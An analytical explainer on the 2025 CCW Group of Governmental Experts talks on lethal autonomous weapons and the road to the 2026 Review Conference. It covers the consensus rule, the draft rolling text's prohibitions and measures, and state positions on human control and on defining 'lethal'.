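# The 2025 UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons and the 2026 Review Conference

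## The Geneva talks, their mandate and the draft text

Lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) are weapons that, once activated, find and attack targets without further action by a human operator. Governments have discussed them in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon. In 2025 the treaty's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) met twice, from 3 to 7 March and from 1 to 5 September, to work on a draft of possible rules. The group adopted its final report in September 2026 and submitted it to the November 2026 Review Conference, a meeting the treaty's parties normally hold every five years. The report recommended that the parties endorse the agreed elements and decide by consensus how the work should continue.

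### The convention and its consensus rule

States adopted the CCW in 1980. The main convention contains only general provisions, and the rules about weapons are in separate protocols. *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blanchard and Goussac, 2025), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, lists five protocols, which cover weapons whose fragments X-rays cannot detect in the body, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and the explosive remnants of war. All five are based on two older rules of international humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs conduct in armed conflict. One rule bans indiscriminate attacks, and the other bans weapons of a nature to cause unnecessary suffering.

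Each party to the convention chooses which protocols to join, so membership varies. *Majorities, Not Consensus* (Rosert, 2021) lists 125 parties to the convention in January 2021, 118 to the protocol on undetectable fragments and 96 to the one on explosive remnants. A protocol on autonomous weapons would bind only the states that joined it. But a state that did not intend to join could stop the others from adopting it, because the convention's parties decide by consensus.

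Consensus here means that no party has to vote for a text, but a single formal objection blocks it. The rule has little written basis. Tim Caughley of the UN's disarmament research institute, writing in Disarmament Insight (2011), pointed out that Article 8 of the convention only requires parties to adopt new protocols "in the same manner as this Convention", and that the rules of procedure do not use the word "consensus" either. The delegates of 1980 did adopt the convention without a vote. According to Rosert, they did so because they could not agree on how to vote, and the UN's legal office advised in 1995 that this failure to agree did not bind later meetings to the same procedure. She proposed keeping consensus as the aim, with a two-thirds majority as the fallback. This argument does not affect the GGE, because its mandate expressly requires it to work and to adopt its report by consensus.

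Vetoes at the CCW led supporters of bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions to conclude their own treaties elsewhere, in 1997 and 2008. Human Rights Watch's *Countering Consensus through Humanitarian Disarmament* (2021) recounts how a few countries blocked progress on both incendiary and autonomous weapons at the CCW's 2021 Review Conference. States can also veto the rules of procedure. *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (Varella, 2024) reports that in November 2024 Russia would confirm the rules only if the annual meeting of the parties restricted observers' role, so the meeting went ahead informally. Russia attached a similar condition to the GGE's sessions. In March 2026 its delegate accepted the rules on the understanding that non-governmental groups would make no accusations against states, and said the acceptance would be void if they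 did, according to the machine-made transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026).

There is a serious case for accepting slow progress in the CCW. Its 128 parties include all the major military powers, and the group's Chair has argued that a slow agreement that includes them all is worth more than a quick text with little support among militarily important states. The cluster munitions treaty, by comparison, achieved a ban, but Caughley noted that it went too far for key producers and users of the weapon. Support for the CCW route depends largely on whether one thinks a treaty without the main producers restrains anybody.

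### From informal meetings to a mandate

In 2013 Christof Heyns, the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, called for national moratoriums on what he termed lethal autonomous robotics. Later that year, Brazil and France suggested that the CCW take up the matter, and its parties agreed to informal meetings of experts, which took place in 2014, 2015 and 2016. At the end of 2016 the parties replaced these meetings with the GGE, which first met in November 2017. Any party may take part in the GGE, and other states, international organisations and civil society groups may attend as observers.

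The group's main product in its early years was a list of eleven guiding principles, adopted in 2019. They state, among other things, that IHL applies fully to these weapons and that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them, because accountability cannot pass to a machine. The principles did not address what states should do. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* lists four options discussed in 2018 and 2019: a binding treaty, a political declaration, further work on how existing law applies, and no new legal measures. The group could not agree on one. Its 2020 session ended without an agreed substantive report, and in 2021 it could not even agree on how to record its discussions.

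The mandate of November 2023 was a way around that deadlock. The CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties' *Final report* (2025) reproduces it in full. The group was to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", along with "other possible measures". An "instrument" might be a new protocol that binds the states that join it, a political declaration that binds nobody, or an agreed explanation of existing law. Agreeing on "elements" would also postpone the decision, since elements are material for an instrument and states would still have to negotiate the instrument itself. The Chair told UN members in New York in May 2025 that a legally binding agreement, which the UN Secretary-General and the president of the Red Cross had called for, went beyond his mandate.

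The mandate left open what kind of document the talks would produce, so states that wanted a treaty and states that opposed one could work on the same text. But they had to argue over the choice of verbs without knowing whether the text would become a treaty.

The mandate required the group to report to the Seventh Review Conference in November 2026, but asked it to finish as soon as possible, "preferably before the end of 2025". The group had ten meeting days a year, split in 2025 between two sessions, and it did not finish by the preferred date.

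### The rolling text

Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, chaired the group for all three years. Four diplomats from Australia, Brazil, the Philippines and Switzerland assisted him as "Friends of the Chair". *Time to Safeguard Humanity from Automated Harm* (Varella, 2025) describes how they divided the work before the March 2025 session. The Chair kept the first part of the draft, on what counts as a LAWS, while the Friends guided discussion of the rest and sounded out delegations and capitals between sessions.

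The draft dates from the second session of 2024, when the Chair combined the proposals from the first session into a single document. He called it the rolling text because he meant to revise it after each round. *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, in den Bosch's New York briefing, describes it as his "best guess" at what a set of elements could look like. Its five numbered parts are called boxes. Box I characterises the weapons, Box II deals with the application of IHL, Box III contains prohibitions and regulations, Box IV contains further measures, and Box V deals with responsibility and accountability.

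The two sessions of 2025 produced the 18 December version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the source of the rules described below. Its opening lines state that the group "provisionally found consensus" on the wording, but that nothing has reached consensus until everything has. When the Chair presented the text in March 2026, he called it an honest attempt to take account of comments that sometimes diverged.

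The text follows a two-tier approach, which is common in arms control. The first tier prohibits weapons and uses that would be unlawful in all circumstances. The second sets limits and requirements for all others. Blanchard and Goussac observe that this structure works equally well for a document that describes existing law and one that creates new law, which helps to explain why so many states could support it.

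In treaty drafting, "shall" creates a duty and "should" makes a recommendation. "Must" is less settled, and in documents without legal force of their own it often refers to a duty established elsewhere. The December text was a draft and bound no one, but its verbs show which rules the drafters already regarded as law and which they were only prepared to recommend.

| Rule in the December 2025 text | Wording | Is it already law? |
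|---|---|---|
| Box III, paragraphs 1 to 3: prohibited weapons and attacks | "It is prohibited" | Yes |
| Box III, paragraph 4: making, acquiring, stockpiling and transferring unlawful systems | "shall" | Not as a general rule |
| Box III, paragraph 5: use only in accordance with IHL | "may only" | Yes |
| Box IV: legal reviews, testing, training, measures against bias | "should" | Legal reviews are, for many states |
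| Box V, paragraphs 2, 4 and 5: accountability, suppression of violations, investigation | "must" | Largely |
| Box V, paragraph 3: interfaces, guidance, training | "should" | Not in this specific form |

### What the draft prohibits

Box II entirely restates existing law. Under that law, the right to choose means of warfare is limited, and IHL covers all weapons, including future ones. IHL imposes its obligations on states, parties to conflicts and individuals, not on machines. The last paragraph repeats the Martens clause, a nineteenth-century formula that also appears in the CCW's preamble. Under the clause, custom, humanity and public conscience still protect civilians and combatants where no treaty covers their case. Varella complained that the group had spent substantial time reformulating existing law when it could have worked on new rules.

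The Chair told observers at a meeting on 28 January 2026 that Box II deals with existing obligations and Box III with obligations specific to LAWS, according to *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026). The first five paragraphs of Box III do not really fit that description.

Paragraph 1 prohibits the use of LAWS that are of a nature to cause unnecessary suffering, are inherently indiscriminate, or otherwise cannot be used in compliance with IHL. The first two grounds are the general rules on which the CCW is based. The third is circular because it forbids the use of weapons that nobody can lawfully use. The GGE had already reached almost the same conclusion, in nearly the same words, in 2019.

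Paragraph 2 comes closest to addressing the problem of autonomy. It prohibits using LAWS when their effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as IHL requires in the circumstances. The test applies to each use of a weapon rather than to the weapon itself. A drone that searches for radar signals might meet this test over open sea but fail it over a city, where its user cannot tell what else it may hit. However, the paragraph requires no more foresight than IHL already does. Paragraph 3 forbids attacks on civilians and civilian objects, a rule that applies to any weapon. Paragraph 5 requires compliance with the IHL rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions, under which an attacker must tell military targets from civilians, refrain from attacks whose civilian harm would be excessive, and take care to avoid harming civilians.

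At the January meeting, Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) criticised paragraphs 1 to 5 for largely repeating existing law. The organisation wanted two prohibitions that would go further, one on systems that target people and one on systems that inherently lack human control. A November 2024 version of the rolling text had contained a prohibition of the second kind. The December 2025 text instead states in paragraph 6 that context-appropriate human judgement and control "is needed", and lists measures by which states "should" ensure it.

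Opponents of new law can accept a restatement of existing law, which is a clear advantage under a consensus rule. According to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia was still telling the other parties in September 2026 that existing law applies fully to these weapons and that it saw no convincing argument for additional restrictions. But the group had agreed since 2017 that IHL applies to LAWS. A first tier that prohibits only what every party already accepts as unlawful settles little, and it leaves each state and its own lawyers with the harder question of which systems are unlawful.

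### Reviews, testing and bias

Box IV covers the life of a weapon from early study to deployment and later modification. Under it, states should review whether international law would prohibit the use of a new system in some or all circumstances. They should repeat the review after changes with a "significant impact" on how the system identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its expected effects. They should test systems, including in realistic simulations of the environments where they will operate, and train commanders and operators to understand what the systems can and cannot do. One paragraph deals with unintended bias, for instance in the data behind a system, and another with automation bias, the tendency of people to trust a machine's output over their own judgement.

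The text says that states "should" take these measures, and the introductory sentence describes them as additional to states' legal obligations. Observers objected in January 2026 that reviews, testing and training ought to be duties. Their point was strong on legal reviews, because Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) already obliges its parties to review new weapons, and recommending what the law requires may weaken it. Human Rights Watch therefore asked the Chair to delete the words "in addition to their legal obligations". The phrase can also be read as a safeguard which makes clear that the recommendations replace no existing duty, and the Chair said that he had reorganised Box IV precisely because of worries about dilution. He also faced a practical difficulty, since some CCW parties, including the United States, have never ratified Additional Protocol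 I, and "must" would have implied that they had a treaty duty they had not accepted.

The technical criticisms are harder to resolve by changing a verb. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots argued in its March 2026 statement, *Box IV*, that realistic simulations can indicate how simpler, deterministic systems will behave but cannot reliably test more complex ones. If so, the testing rule works worst for the systems that most need it. The coalition also wanted the word "significant" removed because it lets a state that modifies a weapon judge whether its own change requires a new review. At the January meeting, some participants had raised the related problem of continual updates to AI systems and asked that these trigger new training and technical support.

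The December version's provision on data refers to measures to "prevent and mitigate" bias, where the previous version had "detect, correct or mitigate". The Chair also removed a reference to AI models so that the rule would not be limited to them. Stop Killer Robots replied that states can reduce bias but never eliminate it. Some observers wanted an explicit link to the rule of distinction, and there is a good case for one. If a system mistakes civilians of one group for fighters more often than those of another, the fault is a legal problem as well as a technical one. The standard in Box IV, "as much as possible", is also weaker than what IHL requires of an attacker.

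### Who answers for an attack

Box V starts from the 2019 principle that responsibility cannot pass to machines. States must ensure individual accountability for the use of LAWS, including by operating them within a responsible chain of human command. They must take all appropriate steps to prevent and suppress violations by persons or on territory under their jurisdiction, and have effective internal mechanisms to investigate and report incidents that may involve violations. The wording on suppression closely follows Article 14 of the CCW's amended protocol on mines, which uses the verb "shall".

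The supporting measures are also recommendations. States should provide interfaces that operators can understand, instructions consistent with IHL, and training in the limits of a system's autonomous functions. Box V gives their purpose as promoting responsibility and reducing the risk of "unintended engagements". Its first paragraph makes people responsible for "their decisions with regard to LAWS", but the text does not settle who, if anyone, would be responsible for an attack that nobody decided on, in which the commander acted reasonably and the system struck the wrong target. For that case, it offers only some advice on prevention and an investigation afterwards.

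### The dispute over retained weapons

Unlike the paragraphs around it, paragraph 4 of Box III covers more than the use of LAWS. Under its first sentence, states may not make, stockpile, transfer or in any other way obtain LAWS that nobody could use without breaching IHL. The second sentence allows states to retain, acquire or transfer such systems solely for training and for developing countermeasures, in the minimum quantity necessary, and requires them to destroy the systems once that need has passed.

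Several participants in the January 2026 consultation called this exception a loophole. According to Acheson, they objected that it allowed states to develop and acquire prohibited weapons. The objection slightly overstates the case on development, because the exception covers retention, acquisition and transfer, and the word "development" in it refers to countermeasures. Manufacture remains forbidden, which oddly leaves states able to acquire systems that none of them may make.

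The Chair replied that the clause derives from the Convention on Cluster Munitions, which does have a parallel provision. A paper for that treaty's third review conference (2026) lists its comprehensive bans on use, development, production, acquisition, stockpiling, retention and transfer. Article 3 nonetheless lets a party keep a limited number of the weapons for certain purposes, and an army does have some reason to examine a weapon it wants to defend itself against.

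The objectors replied that the cluster munitions treaty is a binding instrument that bans a category of weapon, whereas the draft suggested that states could acceptably keep weapons IHL had already prohibited. They also argued that the draft borrowed the treaty's permission to keep some weapons but left out the reporting and transparency duties that accompany it. One participant called the paragraph a partial representation of an imperfect model and wanted it removed.

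The second answer is stronger. Also, "training" in the treaty means training in detecting, clearing and destroying cluster munitions, while the draft does not qualify the word, so it could cover training soldiers to use the system. An inspector can recognise and count cluster munitions, but whether a LAWS is incapable of lawful use would be a legal judgement for the state that owns it to make. The limits on quantity and the duty to destroy would therefore apply only if a government declared its own weapon unlawful, and without reporting no other state would learn whether it had.

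On 3 September 2026, the day before the group adopted its final report, the Chair announced that he had deleted the paragraph, by then numbered 34, for a different reason. According to the United Nations transcript, he said some delegations could not accept "shall" because it implied treaty language, while "should" risked watering down existing obligations. The December text had used "shall" only in this paragraph. Austria's delegate said the deleted paragraph was the one that had covered manufacturing, which only paragraph 4 did in the December version. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion, which removed both the rule against making the weapons and the exception for training and countermeasures.

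## March 2025: what human control over a weapon should mean

When the group met on 3 March 2025, the draft dealt with human control in Box II, among the statements of existing law. Paragraph 5 of that box called "context-appropriate human control and judgment" essential for compliance with IHL. Delegations disagreed about whether the law requires a human to control a weapon at all, and about whether a commander who sets a weapon's limits before launch and then leaves it alone has controlled it.

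### The week in Geneva

The Chair asked delegations to skip general statements because they already knew one another's national positions. According to the United Nations transcript of the opening meeting, he wanted a full reading of the draft by Wednesday afternoon and further work on Boxes I, III and IV on the last two days. He circulated revised versions of Boxes I and II on 5 March and of Box III on 6 March, according to *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2025), an archive kept by the disarmament programme Reaching Critical Will. States spent much of Monday on Box I, arguing over the word "lethal" and over how many tasks a weapon must perform by itself. They argued over both again in September.

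Late on Monday the Chair opened the debate on Box II. He said he had heard no delegation say that human control should not exist, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *2nd Meeting* (2025). He asked whether the term had to mean direct, real-time oversight by an operator at every stage, or whether control could be more indirect, as with some weapons already in service. The answer mattered, he said, because delegations also had in mind weapons, existing or in development, that their armed forces considered necessary and their lawyers considered lawful.

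On Thursday the Chair gave delegations a short list of guiding questions: whether direct control was necessary, whether indirect control could suffice in some situations even if a human exercised it before the weapon selected a target, and which features of the context should count. Varella (2025), in *Disarmament is Always the Smartest Choice*, called the exchange one of the group's most in-depth debates in recent years, because the Chair pressed delegations to justify their positions and respond to each other. She also recognised many of the arguments from the group's early years.

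### Who wanted which words

By Varella's account, most of the room wanted to keep the phrase or something similar. The United Nations transcripts of Monday and Tuesday show these preferences:

| Wording | Delegations | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Context-appropriate human control and judgment" | Brazil, Canada, Denmark, France, Germany, Norway, Pakistan, Sweden, Switzerland and others; Australia, Finland and the United Kingdom as a compromise | The control needed varies with the weapon, the place and the presence of civilians |
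| "Meaningful human control", or "meaningful" added to the phrase | Austria, Colombia, Costa Rica, El Salvador, Ireland, Panama, Peru, Philippines | Rules out a merely nominal human role |
| "Human control" alone | Russia | Control already includes judgement, and qualifiers invite disputes |
| "Context-appropriate human judgment" | India | Broad enough to include command, control and oversight |
| "Control and human judgment" | United States, South Korea | Closer to what the group agreed in 2019 and 2023 |
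| Deletion from Box II, with "appropriate human involvement" as the alternative | Israel | The phrase could imply constant real-time control |

Brazil gave the fullest explanation of why the phrase needs both "judgement" and "control". It described judgement as the subjective part, in which commanders and operators make decisions about deploying a weapon, guided by doctrine, rules of engagement and training. It described control as the objective part, in which people supervise the weapon's critical functions and correct machine decisions that could cause collateral damage. Pakistan said that a commander who can judge but cannot intervene has only an illusion of oversight. South Africa linked the two words to different levels of responsibility, with control referring to operating the system and judgement to deciding when and how to use it.

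Russia called human control an absolute rule but refused to qualify the term with any adjective. Without a qualifier, each state is free to decide what counts as control. Russia maintained that the 2019 guiding principles already placed these weapons under human control, and the United States replied that the group had never agreed to any such reference. The record narrowly supports the United States. The principles mention a "responsible chain of human command and control", which describes a military hierarchy, and the group's 2023 report requires "control" with regard to these weapons but does not specify that it must be human.

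In the American proposal, "control and human judgment", the word "human" describes only the judgment. This matters because the US delegation had just said that software may lawfully control an autonomous weapon.

### Whether the law already requires control

The United States argued that IHL "does not require human control as such", and that a new overarching standard would be vague and could conflict with existing rules. On Tuesday it added that human control over the critical functions of identifying, selecting and engaging targets cannot always be necessary, because autonomous technology already performs them in weapons that almost every delegation possesses.

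Hardly anyone disputed that the treaties do not mention human control, and Australia, Japan, Pakistan and Stop Killer Robots all accepted this. Pakistan said that earlier weapons had relied on human decisions at the critical moment, so the drafters took human control for granted and had no reason to mention it. That may be historically correct, but a treaty's silence can also mean that states left a matter unregulated.

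Norway had a better argument because it started from what the group had already agreed. In 2019 the group accepted that human judgement is essential for compliance with IHL and that humans must apply its rules. Norway reasoned that if someone judges that an attack would be lawful in one place and unlawful in another, the judgement has no effect unless that person has some influence over the weapon. It added that human control still allows software to assist the human.

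The American argument from practice depends on what humans are expected to control. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) told the group that it wanted humans to control a weapon's effects. It did not ask for direct or physical control of the weapon at all times, because a weapon under such control would no longer be autonomous. States would achieve control over effects by prohibiting systems whose effects nobody can control and restricting where the others operate, so that users can anticipate what will happen. A ship's gun that fires automatically at incoming missiles over empty sea could meet that standard, so the existence of such guns does not count against requiring this kind of control.

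The United States also objected to the order of work. It was willing to negotiate specific measures but asked why states would need a label once they had agreed on those. Norway conceded that this was a fair point but still wanted both, arguing that the concept guides the search for measures and the measures then settle what it means. Austria proposed opening Box III with a sentence saying that states would achieve human control through the measures listed there, and suggested that a technical annex of good practices might follow. Paragraph 7 of the December text has much the same structure, without the annex.

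States also disagreed about when the duty begins. Brazil wanted the control paragraph to cover the development of weapons as well as their use, and Pakistan argued that regulating the moment of attack cannot fix biased training data or unpredictable behaviour. The United States answered that a violation of IHL occurs when somebody uses a weapon unlawfully, not when a developer omits a measure. India also wanted limits only on use and effects. Norway agreed with Brazil's aim but said the proposed edit would make control a condition for lawful development, whereas the duty is to develop weapons so that humans can control them. The December text refers to "use and effects" in the control paragraph, and adds at the end of Box III that states must also take the box's rules into account in design and development.

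### The argument from precision

The American delegation also defended autonomy on humanitarian grounds. Varella quotes it as saying that autonomous technologies can make weapons more precise and reduce the risk to civilians. The delegation argued that if a computer's decision on the battlefield saves lives, using the computer is more ethical and more consistent with the law than letting civilians die. It said states should not "privilege the dumb weapons of the past".

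The legal part of this argument is sound. The rule of precautions obliges an attacker to choose means and methods that minimise civilian harm, so a more discriminating weapon has a legal advantage. Whether autonomous weapons are more discriminating is a question of fact, and the answer may differ between systems and environments. The American statement was conditional on the computer saving lives.

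Varella replied that advocates of armed drones had also promised precision, yet drone strikes had caused thousands of civilian casualties. Varella added that Israel's Lavender system had been instrumental in killing civilians in Gaza, and that experts had warned that language models sold to militaries gave "worthless" advice. These examples are good evidence against taking promises of precision on trust. They are weaker evidence about autonomous weapons, because people fly the drones and Lavender proposed targets for people to approve. None of the examples compares the same kind of attack with and without a human operator.

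Lavender raises a problem for the American preference for judgement over control. US policy since 2012 has required weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", with the level depending on the system and the mission. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), an analysis of the US position, reports that operators working with Lavender sometimes spent only twenty seconds on a target and often acted as a rubber stamp, although the system had a reported error rate of 10 per cent. A human judged every target, but the judgement was worth little, and Austria wanted the word "meaningful" to exclude this kind of nominal role. The case should also worry anyone who thinks an operator's approval is enough to establish control.

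The precision argument does not really count against the phrase in the draft. It would count against requiring a human to approve every strike, if machines did better without that approval, but neither the ICRC nor Switzerland read the phrase that way. A weapon that reliably hits only what its user intends is also easier to control in the ICRC's sense.

### What Box III would require of a commander

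In the December 2025 version of the GGE on LAWS text, paragraph 7 of Box III lists five measures to ensure the judgement and control that paragraph 6 calls for. The words "inter alia" mean the list is not exhaustive.

In an invented example, a commander wants to stop enemy armour from using a valley road. She launches a drone that will search an eight-by-five-kilometre area for two hours. The drone compares what its sensors detect with a list of armoured vehicle types and, without anyone approving each strike, may attack up to three vehicles.

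Measure A calls for a responsible chain of command and for a human to assess the legal obligations, with due regard for ethical considerations. The commander has to ask whose armour is in the valley, who else uses the road and whether the civilian harm she expects would be excessive. Since she will not see the vehicles, she has to make these judgements for all three possible attacks before the drone leaves.

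Under measure B, those responsible must be able to adequately anticipate and control the weapon's effects, including through limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. The text gives no figures for these limits. Each limit reduces what the commander has to foresee. Her estimate of the traffic, for example, is more likely to hold for two hours than for two days. But the limits work only if she also has good information. On a road full of civilian cars, even a ten-minute search might be too risky.

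Measure C prevents the system from significantly changing its mission parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning during the mission. If the drone finds no armour, it may not add lorries to its target list or move to the next valley. The text does not define "significantly", but changing the search route is presumably acceptable. A harder case is a drone that starts attacking on a weaker resemblance, because its target list would stay the same but more civilian vehicles would match it.

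Measure D requires that people can deactivate the weapon in a timely manner "and/or" that it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. With a working radio link, the commander could call off the drone if refugees entered the valley after an hour. The "and/or" also permits a drone without a link if it disables itself, for instance at the end of its two hours. Until then, nobody could stop it from attacking an armoured vehicle in the middle of the refugees. Armies have a reason to want this option because an enemy can jam radio links, but without a link the commander loses the last chance to correct a mistaken forecast.

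Measure E confines the weapon to a defined perimeter and to "military objects". The enemy's armoured vehicles satisfy this condition, but the drone might not be able to tell them from an armoured ambulance, which IHL protects. The draft that delegations discussed in March referred to "objects that are military objectives by nature". That phrase covers tanks but not a farmhouse that becomes a lawful target only because soldiers fire from it. Stop Killer Robots (2025) welcomed the March wording as an attempt to address weapons that target people, and asked for explicit rules on them. "Military objects" is looser and is not the usual legal term, but it too suggests that targets should be things rather than people.

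The hypothetical drone could therefore comply with all five measures even if no human ever saw its targets. The December text accepts indirect control, at least in some contexts, which answers the Chair's question from Thursday. The list does not include the duty of constant real-time control that Israel feared. It also omits an earlier provision that the effects of LAWS should be "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" to those responsible for their use. In January 2026, Human Rights Watch asked the Chair to restore this provision. If the drone struck an ambulance, traceability and explainability would help an investigator find out why. The four requirements were back in the draft by August 2026, when the ICRC (2026) endorsed them.

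### From March to the December text

On 12 and 13 May the UN General Assembly held informal consultations in New York, open to all UN members. According to the UN's disarmament office, UNODA, the consultations were meant to support the Geneva group and cover matters it had not discussed in detail. The programme in Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2025 Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) included sessions on security and ethics as well as law.

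At his briefing there, the Chair presented a new version of the rolling text, dated 12 May, which changed the phrase to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". In March, South Korea had suggested putting "judgement" before "control", but without "context-appropriate". As a test case, the Chair also asked the meeting whether an operator who takes a device out of its box before use is intervening. He said "Probably not", but asked where exactly the line should be.

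Later in May he circulated a background paper, CRP.1, on judgement, control and the critical functions of these weapons. The paper implied that kill switches are a form of direct control and pre-set parameters a form of indirect control. At an online consultation on 28 May, Human Rights Watch (2025) discussed both examples and agreed that control need not be absolute. However, a kill switch helps only if the operator has time to use it, and parameters become less reliable the further ahead they are set. Human Rights Watch wanted humans to exercise control at the time of the attack, because proportionality depends on circumstances that change quickly. The invented drone would probably fail that test in its second hour, and a drone without a radio link might fail it sooner.

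Human Rights Watch also distrusted the word "context". Supporters of cluster munitions had often said that armies could use them safely against tanks in a desert, but states that owned the weapons then used them repeatedly in towns. The example shows that a limit is weak if it depends on where an army promises to fight, which is a reason to prefer limits built into the weapon, such as a fixed perimeter or an automatic shutdown. Different settings may still call for different degrees of control.

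Eleven European states submitted their own working paper, WP.4, on the "human element". Reaching Critical Will lists the sponsors as Bulgaria, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden. The title avoided the contested nouns, on which the sponsors themselves had differed. Finland had preferred "involvement" and Norway "meaningful human control".

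By November 2025 a large group of states had written in a joint paper, *CCW/MSP/2025/WP.5* (2025), of "growing convergence" around the Chair's phrase. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* notes that in the December text the Chair moved the phrase from Box II to Box III, which covers obligations specific to LAWS. The move addressed the objections Australia and Israel had raised in March to placing the phrase among existing rules, but it also weakened Pakistan and Norway's claim that human control follows from existing law. The United States did not accept the phrase in Box III either, and in March 2026 it proposed wording without the word "control".

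## September 2025: which weapons the text covers and who was ready to negotiate

The draft's measures on human control apply only to weapons that fit the characterisation of LAWS in Box I. A state whose system fell outside Box I would still have to obey IHL but could disregard those measures. When the group met again from 1 to 5 September 2025, the Chair focused his redrafting on Box I.

The Chair had held four online consultations since March, according to Mei Ching Liu of RSIS, a Singapore school of international studies that observed both sessions. Reaching Critical Will's archive lists a revised Box I from 3 September, additional suggestions for it from 4 September, and the Chair's further thoughts on critical functions from 5 September. Liu found the week productive, but delegations left Geneva still disagreeing about which weapons they were discussing.

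### Whether "lethal" narrows the text

The word "lethal" is in the group's mandate, and several states wanted it to limit which weapons the text covers. In March, Russia argued that lethality requires, "as a very minimum", ending lives. It conceded that the term might also include harm to people's health, but not damage to objects. Singapore proposed defining lethal weapons as those "designed to kill". Varella also counted Israel, South Korea and the United States among the states that supported restrictive readings.

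According to the UN transcript, part of the Israeli delegate's argument was that including non-lethal force could draw the group into law enforcement, which lies outside the CCW's mandate and expertise. He wanted to keep the word "lethal" but was wary of defining it, because earlier meetings had shown how much states disagreed about its meaning.

India's *Statements/Interventions during the First Session of GGE on LAWS* (2025) gives the narrowest reading of "lethal". India would count a weapon as lethal only if its makers designed it to have a lethal effect and someone then used it to cause one. A test that depends on use fits poorly with a draft that also covers reviews, trials and training, which take place before the weapon is used.

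India's *Working Paper* (2025), submitted in May as WP.3, argued that any framework should regulate only systems designed for use against humans, because the legal and ethical questions arise mainly from people delegating life-and-death decisions to machines. This makes sense as a view about human dignity, but it leaves out a good deal of IHL, which also protects homes and waterworks and can make an attack on a waterworks unlawful even if nobody dies.

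Norway objected that a text about weapons designed to kill humans would in effect cover only anti-personnel systems. Such a text would also fit badly with Box III of the December draft, which advises states to use LAWS only against "military objects", not people. The narrow scope would depart from CCW precedent too, since one of the convention's protocols bans lasers designed to blind, which injure without killing.

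The ICRC and several states, including Costa Rica, Finland, Pakistan and the Philippines, preferred to delete "lethal". As a compromise, the ICRC proposed defining a lethal system as one that can injure or kill people, or damage, destroy or neutralise objects. Brazil presented this definition to the meeting, and Colombia, Peru and Sierra Leone supported it. The United States suggested putting a clarification in a separate paragraph. The ICRC liked that structure but wanted the wording to include weapons that can maim but not kill, and weapons that damage objects without destroying them.

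The Chair's text of 12 May contained a second paragraph on the point. Stop Killer Robots welcomed this paragraph in its statement of 1 September, *Box I* (2025), because it made clear that "lethal" did not limit which weapons the text covered. Liu thought the broader definition was the most likely reason opponents of the word had become willing to accept it by September. Observers still objected that IHL contains no concept of lethality.

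In December the Chair took the definition out again. Sub-paragraph B of the new Box I states instead that a weapon that is a LAWS remains one even if it can be used "in a way that does not result in loss of life", for example to damage objects or cause injury. The ICRC's definition would have made a drone built only to wreck radar antennas lethal. Sub-paragraph B applies only to systems that already count as LAWS, so a government that agreed with Singapore could argue that the drone is not one.

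The broad reading is still the better one, because the only test in paragraph 1 is whether a system can engage a target, and a radar antenna is a target. The Chair also proposed opening words that would limit the characterisation to the scope of the CCW, which should ease Israel's worry about policing. Those words were still in square brackets, which usually mark wording that states have not agreed.

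### Which tasks the weapon must perform

Delegations also disagreed about how much of an attack a weapon must carry out by itself to count as a LAWS. India, Israel, Singapore and South Korea wanted the critical functions to be cumulative, meaning that a system would qualify only if it identified, selected and engaged its target without human help. Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, Sierra Leone and Switzerland feared this would exclude too many systems.

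Sierra Leone described the case that worried them, in which people identify the targets and the machine selects and attacks. For example, an intelligence officer might find a missile battery of four launchers in aerial photographs and load its description into a loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area until it attacks. The munition would then choose which launcher to strike and when.

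| Version of Box I | What the weapon must do by itself | Does it cover the munition? |
|---|---|---|
| 26 July 2024 | "select and engage" | Yes |
| 26 November 2024 | "identify and/or select, and engage" | Yes, because it selects and engages |
| 12 May 2025 and the September drafts | Selection and engagement broadly accepted, identification in dispute | Yes, unless identification is a separate requirement |
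| 18 December 2025 | "identify, select, and engage", with sub-paragraph A | Probably, depending on the meaning of "parameters" |

The July 2024 wording, which the British organisation Article 36 reproduced in *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024), was the simplest. The November version, which delegations had before them in March, was broader. Minor and Moyes of Article 36 thought it captured the right systems (*Key comments on the current CCW GGE ‘rolling text’ on autonomous weapons*, 2025).

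Brazil, Austria and the ICRC asked the supporters of a cumulative test which weapons they wanted to exclude. Israel gave a good example, the ordinary homing missile. A person fires it towards a particular target, and the missile finds that target by recognising a signal. It identifies and engages the target, so a literal reading of "identify and/or select, and engage" would cover it. Armies have used such missiles for decades, and Israel saw no real issue of autonomy in them.

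The ICRC did not want to regulate homing missiles for that reason either. It read the November wording as always requiring both selection and engagement, although the grammar hardly supports this. It uses "identify" to mean drawing up a general target profile or a list of potential targets, and "select" to mean matching a specific person or object against that profile or list. Its test was whether a human chose the specific target, which excludes homing missiles but includes loitering munitions.

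"Select and engage" expresses the same test and is also the basis of American policy. In a 2024 submission to the UN, the United States explained that its definition depends on whether people can rely on a weapon to select and engage targets. It advised against using levels of autonomy or technical criteria, which might become obsolete. In 2025 it gave the group another paper, WP.6, on "the autonomy aspect" of LAWS.

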